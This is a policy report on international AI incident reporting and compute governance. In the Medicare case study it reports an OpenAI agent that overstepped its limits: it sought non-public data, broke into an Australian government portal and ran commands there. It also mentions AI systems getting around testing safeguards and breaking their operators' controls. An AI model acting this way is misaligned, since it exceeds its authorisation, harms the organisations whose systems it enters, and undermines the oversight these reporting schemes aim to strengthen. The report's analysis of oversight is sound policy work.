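A safe harbour would go further by protecting a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions, such as reporting quickly and completely. For example, NASA has collected confidential safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator since 1976. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

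Aviation's system of protected incident reporting would be harder to copy for frontier AI. NASA can remove a pilot's name and leave a useful report, because thousands of other pilots could have written it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one had the incident. The protection would also go to rich companies instead of individual employees, and if it were broad, a developer could escape responsibility by reporting the incident first. Affected organizations such as Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police could then find it harder to get compensation or even a full explanation.

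It is also unclear how much legal risk deters companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 without a safe harbour. But some disclosures came after a victim or an outside researcher had found the problem, and nobody knows how many incidents companies did not disclose.

A sensible compromise would bar the use of the report as evidence but let courts obtain the underlying logs and emails. The protection would apply only if the company reported on time and told anyone affected, and would not cover deliberate or reckless conduct. It is most justified for near misses, because they leave no injured party to compensate and outsiders are least likely to discover them. GovAI's proposal to start with a pilot is reasonable, since a pilot could show whether protected companies report more.

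### Has anyone adopted the OECD's form?

The OECD encouraged national authorities to try out its form, but it isn't clear that any government has adopted it. The European Commission has shown the most visible interest. When it published draft guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems in September 2025, it said it wanted to encourage alignment with the OECD's work, which is weaker than using the same 29 criteria.

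Uptake of the OECD's form has been slow even though three of the four co-chairs of the expert group behind it came from the Commission, NIST and the US AI Safety Institute. NIST also helped write the October 2026 guidance, yet that guidance defines a new type of event based on an agent's behaviour. The agencies had a good reason for this, since the OECD's form predates the incidents of 2026 and mainly covers harm. It has a field for how autonomous the system was, but none for whether the agent broke its operator's controls, when the developer found out or when the developer told the people affected.

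California's law requires a developer to report the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies for reporting and whether it involved internal use of a model. Of these four items, only the description is mandatory on the OECD's form. A report could therefore be valid in California but incomplete under the OECD's format, or the reverse.

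## How incident reports could cross borders

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website where the Australian government publishes statistics about Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released in November. At the Medicare portal, it got the server to carry out its instructions, and it read parts of internal program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

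OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

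Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long". But a better channel would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI may have taken almost eight weeks to learn of the breach, and no channel could have carried its warning before then. A deadline would have shortened the next four weeks, and a proper address would have saved most of the last nine days. ASD contacted OpenAI the day after it heard about the breach.

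### Routes that already existed

No law seems to have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that government sources thought it unlikely that the company had broken Australian law. Laws on cyberattacks usually require the attacked organisation to report, and Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach. The breach was probably below California's reporting threshold, and a report there would have gone to a state emergency office rather than to Canberra. Australia and the United States belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, but it works on testing methods and isn't an alert service.

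ASD takes reports of cyber incidents around the clock and works closely with American agencies through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The quickest route would have been for OpenAI to phone ASD, or to tell an American agency that knew whom to call. Australia could then have had the news in August without any new agreement. A country outside such an alliance, such as Bolivia or Vietnam, would have fewer contacts to rely on.

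OpenAI instead followed the custom of security researchers, who report a flaw to the system's owner at whatever address the owner publishes. That works well enough when an outsider has found a flaw, but it is a poor way for a company to tell a government that the company's own agent has already used one to get in.

### Four proposals in seven weeks

Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. Two days earlier, he had endorsed an international appeal for governments to share reports of serious AI incidents. Three more proposals had appeared by early November.

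| Proposal (2026) | Who is involved | What it offers on incidents | Public result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 leaders at its launch | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | A leaders' meeting and a promise of expert talks |
| US–China channel, 25 September | The United States and China | Direct alerts about serious incidents | Agreed in principle, with no published threshold or contact point |
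| Singapore's pilot, 28 October | Any interested country or organisation | Common categories and secure exchange, including near misses | No announced launch |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | Aligned classification and timely sharing | No announced mechanism |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the first appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The presidents and prime ministers behind it point to recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also ask United Nations members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

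The world leaders' call for oversight of frontier AI mentions incidents only in the phrase "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The leaders didn't define a serious incident or say who would receive the reports. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not endorsed it at launch.

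At a follow-up meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot for sharing incident reports. Interested countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to record. They would then test ways to collect and exchange reports securely, and decide later whether to build a wider system. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that Wong used aviation as his model and wants to include near misses that existing rules don't cover.

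Wong also wants reports from the businesses and governments that use AI, because most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. These reports would give authorities a second source, but they might still have missed the Medicare breach, since Services Australia was not using the OpenAI agent that broke in. The categories would need to cover outsiders affected by an AI system as well as its users.

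The pilot would be voluntary and respect security and commercial secrets. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Finland and Norway promised expert talks after the meeting but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

### What the Paris signatories agreed to

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and the signatories. The governments that signed are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China and Australia did not sign, and neither did Singapore, which had proposed the pilot twelve days earlier. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese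 developers did not sign either.

The signatories "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and developers "commit to disclose" known risks. The signatories also commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning. But the wording is much weaker in the sentence that covers incident reports in detail, where they "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, of sharing timely information, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They could meet that last commitment by holding one meeting and concluding that no mechanism would help.

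Still, the declaration has a broad scope, covering exchanges between governments, between companies, and between governments and companies. It includes "material precursor signals of serious harm", which should cover at least some near misses. It also refers to "AI control incidents" without defining them, but American agencies had defined the term about three weeks earlier. If the signatories adopt that definition, they will use the same category as the United States, which didn't sign.

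Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the Paris text but that it would never work without penalties and follow-up by regulators. The FATF has reviewers who keep checking compliance, but the Paris signatories appointed none.

Neither the declaration nor Singapore's proposal seems to have had much public follow-up since. According to The Insider, the Australian government meanwhile plans its own AI safety legislation for 2027, and Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, has said that incident reports must be prompt, complete and sent to the right place. In his view, OpenAI's report met none of these requirements.

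### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been trying to set up an emergency channel for AI since 2023. In 2024, American officials went to Switzerland to discuss runaway AI, but people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side treated the danger as academic and turned the discussion to American export controls. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The idea of a channel came back in May 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments.

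Both governments confirmed the September agreement. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the White House had announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same from the Chinese side. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

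Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. But they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Officials were due to hold the next AI dialogue on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN, but there seems to be no public account of what it produced.

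The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks, as China's commerce ministry explained in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This helps because senior officials already meet regularly, but it also ties the channel to a recurring dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

A hotline is also useful only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a more reliable channel in 1988, when they opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres with permanent staff who exchanged routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests. Regular use lets staff confirm that the line works before they need it in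 a crisis.

Experts also disagree about which incidents the US–China channel should cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

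### Regimes with a longer record

Other dangerous technologies have had international reporting for decades. The figures below are approximate where membership or reporting changes from year to year.

| Regime | Legal force | Participation | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale | None | About 80 countries | The public |
| International Reporting System for Operating Experience (nuclear power) | None | A little over 30 countries, about 80 reports a year | Officials and engineers in participating countries |
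| Aviation accident investigation | Binding treaty | 193 states; 96 of 214 investigations over five years led to a compliant report | The public, once a state publishes the final report |
| Confidence-building reports under the Biological Weapons Convention | Political commitment under a binding treaty | About 100 of almost 190 parties | Other parties; each country decides whether to publish |

The nuclear event scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990 so that countries could describe events to the public in the same terms. They ask governments to share events of level 2 or above, if possible within 24 hours. But each country rates its own events, and early ratings can be far too low. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level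 4, then raised it to 5 a week after the accident and to 7 after a month.

Engineers learn more from the two agencies' other system, which began in 1980 as the Incident Reporting System. A national coordinator explains what failed at a power station and why, so that engineers elsewhere can look for the same weakness in their own plants. The system receives about 80 reports a year, which is few for more than 400 reactors, but coordinators are supposed to pick events with lessons for others.

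Governments wanted a legal duty to report the worst nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union said nothing in public for more than two days after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986, and made its first announcement only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By September governments had adopted the Early Notification Convention, which requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border. The convention was in force by late October, which shows that governments can act quickly on a treaty when a disaster has just frightened them.

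Wong's comparison leaves out that aviation also relies on a treaty. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention and its Annex 13, the state where an airliner crashes must notify the states that registered, operated, designed and built it. Those states can send experts to join the investigation. Yet the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, complained in 2023 that of 214 accident investigations in five years, only 96 had led to a report that met the convention's requirements. If countries often fail to complete a report on a crash everybody knows about, a voluntary pilot programme for AI will probably have many gaps.

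The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In most years since, fewer than half have sent one, and nobody checks the contents. The Soviet Union filed reports in the late 1980s while it was running an enormous secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992.

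### What brings reports in

No treaty compels the reports on nuclear power stations or those on biological research. Almost every country with a nuclear power station takes part in the nuclear reporting system, but only about half of the convention's members currently contribute to the biological one.

Part of the reason is probably that countries get more back from nuclear reports than from the biological forms. An engineer who reports a faulty valve can search several thousand older reports for similar failures, and the IAEA brings national coordinators together to discuss recent events. A health ministry that fills in the biological forms gets very little in return. The small support unit in Geneva collects and circulates the forms but has no mandate to analyse them, and many are available only in their original language. Participation has risen slowly since governments created the unit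 in 2006, and the unit's reminders and an electronic form may have helped.

The nuclear agencies restrict access to the detailed reports so that operators can be frank about their mistakes, but this means the public can't tell whether a country is reporting honestly. Aviation tries to encourage candour by separating investigation from blame, and the sole purpose of an inquiry under Annex 13 is to prevent further accidents. European Union law goes further for smaller occurrences by requiring pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers to report certain events within 72 hours, protecting them from punishment for honest mistakes, and feeding the national reports into a shared European database.

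The nuclear countries differ from the rest in other ways, so these features can't be the whole explanation. Each has a specialised regulator and few operators. An accident in any country also threatens the industry worldwide, as when Germany shut eight reactors after Fukushima. There are few frontier developers as well, and a disaster at one could lead to strict rules for all of them. But developers can also win customers when a competitor is embarrassed, which is a much weaker temptation for power station owners.

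Designers of an AI incident-reporting system would also have to decide whether it should send alerts or share lessons. Services Australia needed an alert with the company's name, the time of the breach and enough detail to fix the vulnerability. An engineer at another developer needs to know why the agent ignored the site's restrictions, and can usually wait a few months and do without the names. Singapore's pilot is mostly for sharing lessons, while the US–China channel is for alerts. If a single form were used for both, reports would probably reach victims too late and reveal too much about companies.

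### Why reports may not arrive

A government can't share an incident with another country if the developer hasn't reported it. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, two policy researchers, argued in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that this lack of reporting is the more urgent problem for the US–China channel. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents. The White House accord commits its signatories to finding and fixing problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting them to a regulator. The American centre that tests frontier models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

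China's government has far more power over its technology companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. Many of the country's best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs. Triolo likewise told VOA that both countries would first need domestic reporting systems and then a common threshold. Even before those systems are complete, a named contact on each side could pass on whatever a company volunteers.

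Sharing an incident report can also cause harm if the report leaks. OpenAI told Services Australia roughly how its agent had got the server to run its commands, and the portal stayed online for five more days. If the same email had gone to 22 governments, a single leak could have shown criminals where to look. Security researchers have a reasonable solution, which is to tell the owner first and withhold the technical details from others until the owner has fixed the flaw. Other governments could get the date, the type of incident and the name of the model immediately.

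Sharing reports with rivals is harder, because an honest report can reveal how capable a model is and where its safeguards fail. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. American officials have similar reasons to be wary of describing their best models to China. The channel could therefore cover what happened to the victim and whether the agent is still active, but omit how the model works. That would be enough to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, though other developers would learn little from it.

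Finally, unreported incidents can be hard to notice. Chernobyl's fallout reached Sweden whether or not Moscow disclosed the accident, but an AI agent may leave only a few odd lines in a server log. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but Services Australia did not. Authorities could compare developers' reports with unexplained intrusions that victims have recorded, which is another reason to collect reports from both. Employees can also raise concerns, and the governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised them confidential channels for doing so. But if the victim notices nothing and neither the developer nor any employee reports the incident, even a well-run exchange will have no sign that a report is missing.

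## Whether compute can be governed by non-binding standards

Training a frontier model is much harder to hide than a break-in by an AI agent, because it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Nvidia designs most of the chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a handful of cloud companies rent them out at scale. A regulator that can't inspect a developer directly can still learn something from its suppliers.

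Rented compute is easier to control than chips that a company owns. A government usually can't track a chip after a dealer sells it abroad, but a compute provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) therefore opposed the complete ban on renting to Chinese companies that a bill in Congress had proposed, and recommended that cloud companies check their biggest customers instead, much as banks check theirs.

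### What compute providers would copy from banks

Banks call these checks know-your-customer (KYC) rules. In Egan and Heim's version, the rules apply only to customers whose total use passes a threshold. They suggested starting at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, a run that cost an estimated $50 million. The provider would then take five steps:

1. Identify the customer, including its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, and check the answers against government registers.
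2. Watch how much compute the customer uses. Providers bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into operations, so they can start the checks before a customer reaches the threshold.
3. Keep records of the customers it served and those it turned away.
4. Report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include unclear funding, a request for far more compute than today's best models need, and a home country on the FATF's black list.
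5. Refuse service where the law forbids it.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud providers, who would also protect models from theft and verify some of what customers tell regulators, such as how much compute a training run used. Governments already use private companies this way when they make airlines check passengers' identities. For AI, the attraction is that regulators would get evidence that doesn't come from the developers themselves.

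The history of financial crime rules for banks is a reason not to rely on goodwill. American regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, according to Egan and Heim. Checks on bank customers are also expensive. One estimate, from a company that sells compliance services, put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022. Checks on compute customers should cost far less, because banks have to check millions of ordinary people and a compute provider would have to check only a few very rich customers.

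### A training run split three ways

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and South Korea. Each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 30,000 chips = about 96 days

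A provider that rented out all 30,000 chips would see the whole run. But if the developer rents 10,000 chips from each of three providers, each one sees only about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. If providers have to check and report only customers who reach 10^26 operations, none of the three has to check or report this developer.

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers have long avoided these reports in the same way, by splitting a large deposit between several branches or days. The United States made this a crime, known as structuring.

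Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a deposit, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, which is slower over long distances. But the developer could use the providers one after another. It could train on 30,000 chips at the first provider for 32 days, copy the unfinished model to the second and continue there, then finish at the third. This would take hardly any longer than staying with one provider.

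Shared reporting would largely prevent a developer from hiding a training run by splitting it among three providers. If every provider had to report to a common register any customer that used more than 10^25 operations, the register's operator could add the three totals and detect the full run. The developer would then need more than ten providers to stay hidden. The reports would need only the customer's identity and total use, not its code or data.

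Egan and Heim also want providers to exchange this kind of information, but warn that American antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. A government register would avoid most of that difficulty. The government would still have to recognise three shell companies as one customer, which requires knowing who owns them, and few countries are good at tracing ownership. And if the three providers are in three countries, no national register would record the whole run, which is the best argument for an international standard.

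### Rules in force and rules withdrawn

No international standard of this kind exists. National governments, above all the American one, have made their own rules and often dropped them again.

| Rule | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners report very large clusters of chips | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
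| US customer-identification rule, proposed January 2024 | Cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those that train highly capable models | The government seems never to have made it final |
| US AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Licences for advanced chips worldwide, with quotas for most countries | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers notify the Commission of models above 10^25 operations | In force since August 2025 |
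| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | A licence for chips in data centres that rent substantial compute to Chinese and some other companies | In force, with public comments open until January 2027 |
| US Chip Security Act | A way to check where exported chips are | A bill in Congress |

The first two American rules came closest to Egan and Heim's proposal. Under them, developers and cloud companies would both have reported the same kind of activity to the government, although cloud companies would have reported only on foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted domestic customers included too, because an American company can also train a dangerous model.

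The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the training compute threshold or learning that they will reach it. They must count all the compute used for training, so splitting a run between cloud providers doesn't change their legal duty. But the Act doesn't require cloud companies to report large customers, so the Commission has no routine way to detect a developer that doesn't notify it.

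The diffusion rule limited chip sales by giving most countries a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. This was roughly 50,000 high-end chips (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). The cluster in the example would have used about three fifths of a country's quota. A government could double its quota by giving the United States certain assurances. Companies and allied governments protested, and on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

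American policy has since concentrated on China. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). In May, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even outside the country, but it did not settle whether they could rent the chips instead.

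Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, which at the speed in the example would take a year to perform 9.5 × 10^24 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. This is very low by the standards of frontier training.

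The rule also differs from the older thresholds by limiting how much computing capacity a customer can use at once, so a customer can't get around it by spreading a training run over more months. Spreading the run over more places might work, but a Chinese company that wanted 30,000 chips would need at least 40 unconnected data centres, and coordinating a training run across so many would be very difficult.

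Suppliers are now supposed to obtain records of the data centre's customer checks and treat a refusal as a warning sign (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, The National Law Review, 2026). This resembles the banking model, but the checks concern the customer's nationality, so they would not flag a German company that used the same data centre to train a model with poor safeguards.

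The rule may not survive in its current form. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it the missing authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS now claims much of that authority without the bill, which has passed the House but not the Senate. BIS also maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, a claim that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks. Lawyers who advise affected companies have reason to stress these doubts, but BIS's own earlier advice is reason to take the doubts seriously.

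### What chips, power and records can prove

Outsiders could check a compute rule with three kinds of evidence, and each leaves something out.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (sales records, inspections, location signals) | How many chips a site should have, and whether they are still there | Who is using them |
| Power use | Roughly how much hardware is running | Which customer it serves, or what the work is |
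| Provider's records | Each customer's total use, and probably whether it was training a model | What data the model learned from, or which safety tests the developer ran |

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending the chip a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A fast reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur can therefore confirm that the chip is nearby, but a slow one might mean either that somebody has moved the chip or that the network is busy.

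The American chip industry publicly disagrees about whether such checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that it could meet them. Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing. By December, Nvidia had announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to verify where its chips were (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which makes it hard to argue that such checks are impossible.

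The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among methods, including location signals, inspections and statements from the companies themselves. Company statements would add little, because a smuggler can sign a false one. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill asks for "periodic" audits, which would give an owner time to prepare for an inspection. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice to prevent such preparation.

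Location checks also don't detect remote access. A customer in Beijing can use a chip every day without it ever leaving a Malaysian data centre, so regulators need the provider's records as well.

Power use can help test those records. If each of the 30,000 chips in the example draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site needs roughly 40 megawatts. If the operator declares 30,000 chips but the site uses only 15 megawatts, many of the chips are either idle or have been sent elsewhere. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both their imports of AI chips and their power use, which would make this comparison possible.

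Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably recognise a large training run from billing information and basic technical data, without looking at the customer's code. Training tends to need many closely connected chips for a long time, while a finished model can serve users on smaller groups of chips. The two can still look alike, and a customer who knows what the provider looks for can try to disguise a training run. To prove what data a model learned from, or that a safety test took place, the customer would have to give access to its code or use special hardware that confirms facts about a computation while keeping the data secret. Heim and colleagues said this hardware needed more research.

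### Export controls without a treaty

Governments already have a non-binding agreement that covers sensitive technology, including some chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, has 42 members. They agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and write the lists into their own export laws. Each member decides whether to approve a particular sale. Unlike FATF members, they don't assess one another or publish ratings, so there is no measure of how well they apply the lists.

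Members apply the agreed controls at different speeds. In 2013, they agreed to control software for breaking into computers, and the EU updated its list the following year. The United States proposed its own version in 2015, but security companies objected that they would need licences for routine work, such as telling a foreign colleague about a flaw. The US government withdrew the proposal, persuaded the other members to narrow the wording in 2017, and didn't publish a rule until 2021, seven years after the EU updated its list.

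Members can change the lists only by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can veto any change. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted exports to Russia, and Russia has used its veto to keep new items off the lists. The other members can't easily expel Russia, because it would have to agree to its own removal, as WorldECR (2024) noted. According to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), Russia has also blocked Montenegro's entry, although Montenegro met all the conditions.

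The other members have increasingly bypassed the veto. In September 2024 the United States let exporters send certain new technologies without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) had already adopted or announced such controls, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. A year later the European Commission expanded the EU's list to include items that Russia had blocked, including advanced computing circuits (WorldECR, *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements*, 2025). But members still made small updates to the forum's own lists in 2025, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict.

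This workaround was possible because the countries that agreed with one another make most of the equipment. It is less effective at governing compute that has already left those countries. China, Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not members of the arrangement, though non-members can copy its lists.

The damage also came from Wassenaar's rule that the old list stays in force when members disagree, which lets one government block any addition. In the FATF's evaluations, by contrast, an objector has to persuade everyone else. The FATF also suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, although it too works by consensus. A body that updates compute thresholds would need rules closer to the FATF's, because thresholds quickly become useless if they aren't updated.

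### Thresholds that go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose the amount needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and the developer in the example could train it in 96 days with 3,000 chips. If the regulator never changed the threshold, such models would fall below it and go unnoticed.

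Lowering the threshold covers more customers, most of them harmless. Egan and Heim want regular reviews of the threshold, which could also be raised if society became better at handling the risks. A standard-setter could publish a new figure quickly, but the figure would take effect quickly only where national laws referred directly to the standard.

Compute is a poor guide to some dangers wherever the threshold is set, so compute providers' checks on their customers can't replace safety tests on the model itself. Egan and Heim point out that some models trained with relatively little compute already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They also leave out the compute used to run models after training, which matters more if a model can do better by working longer on each problem.

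### Owners, secrets and middlemen

The banking model works least well for companies such as Google that train models in their own data centres, because they have no provider to check them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by claiming not to be a customer. But the company would then report on itself. Outsiders could use sales records and power use to test its figures to some extent, which they can't do for most answers in a transparency report.

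Confidentiality is a problem even when the provider is a separate company. Cloud customers pay for privacy, and some services make it technically impossible for the provider to see their data. A customer's total compute use is less sensitive than its code, but a rival can still infer from it how large the customer's next model will be. Google, for example, rents compute to Anthropic and also competes with it. Reports should therefore go to a public authority rather than to other providers, and foreign customers will want to know which government can read them.

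Offshore compute providers pose much the same problem as offshore crypto firms, because the customer, the company and the equipment can each be in a different country. Megaspeed, for example, is based in Singapore, operates data centres in Malaysia, and has rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and a criminal investigation followed. Megaspeed told NPR and other news outlets that its business is lawful. The United States added it to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November 2026, about two years after the first inquiry. The authorities needed inspections in Singapore and sales records from Nvidia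 to reach that point, and a provider using less traceable chips would have been harder to investigate.

Nvidia has since begun to act a little like the banks that react to the grey list. It told buyers that it would no longer supply companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. At the same time, it warned them about the legal risks of the Remote Access Security Act, which hadn't become law. A provider that rents 49% of its chips to Chinese firms could still buy more chips under this policy.

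### Countries that want the data centres

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. They gained investment and construction work, and a country that checks customers strictly may lose some of that business to a neighbour that doesn't. The Travel Rule for crypto-assets has the same weakness, since business may move to countries that don't enforce it.

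The United States has answered with its own pressure. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to those four countries and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting. This resembles a grey list that one government writes for its own purposes, with no published method, peer review or agreed way to get off it.

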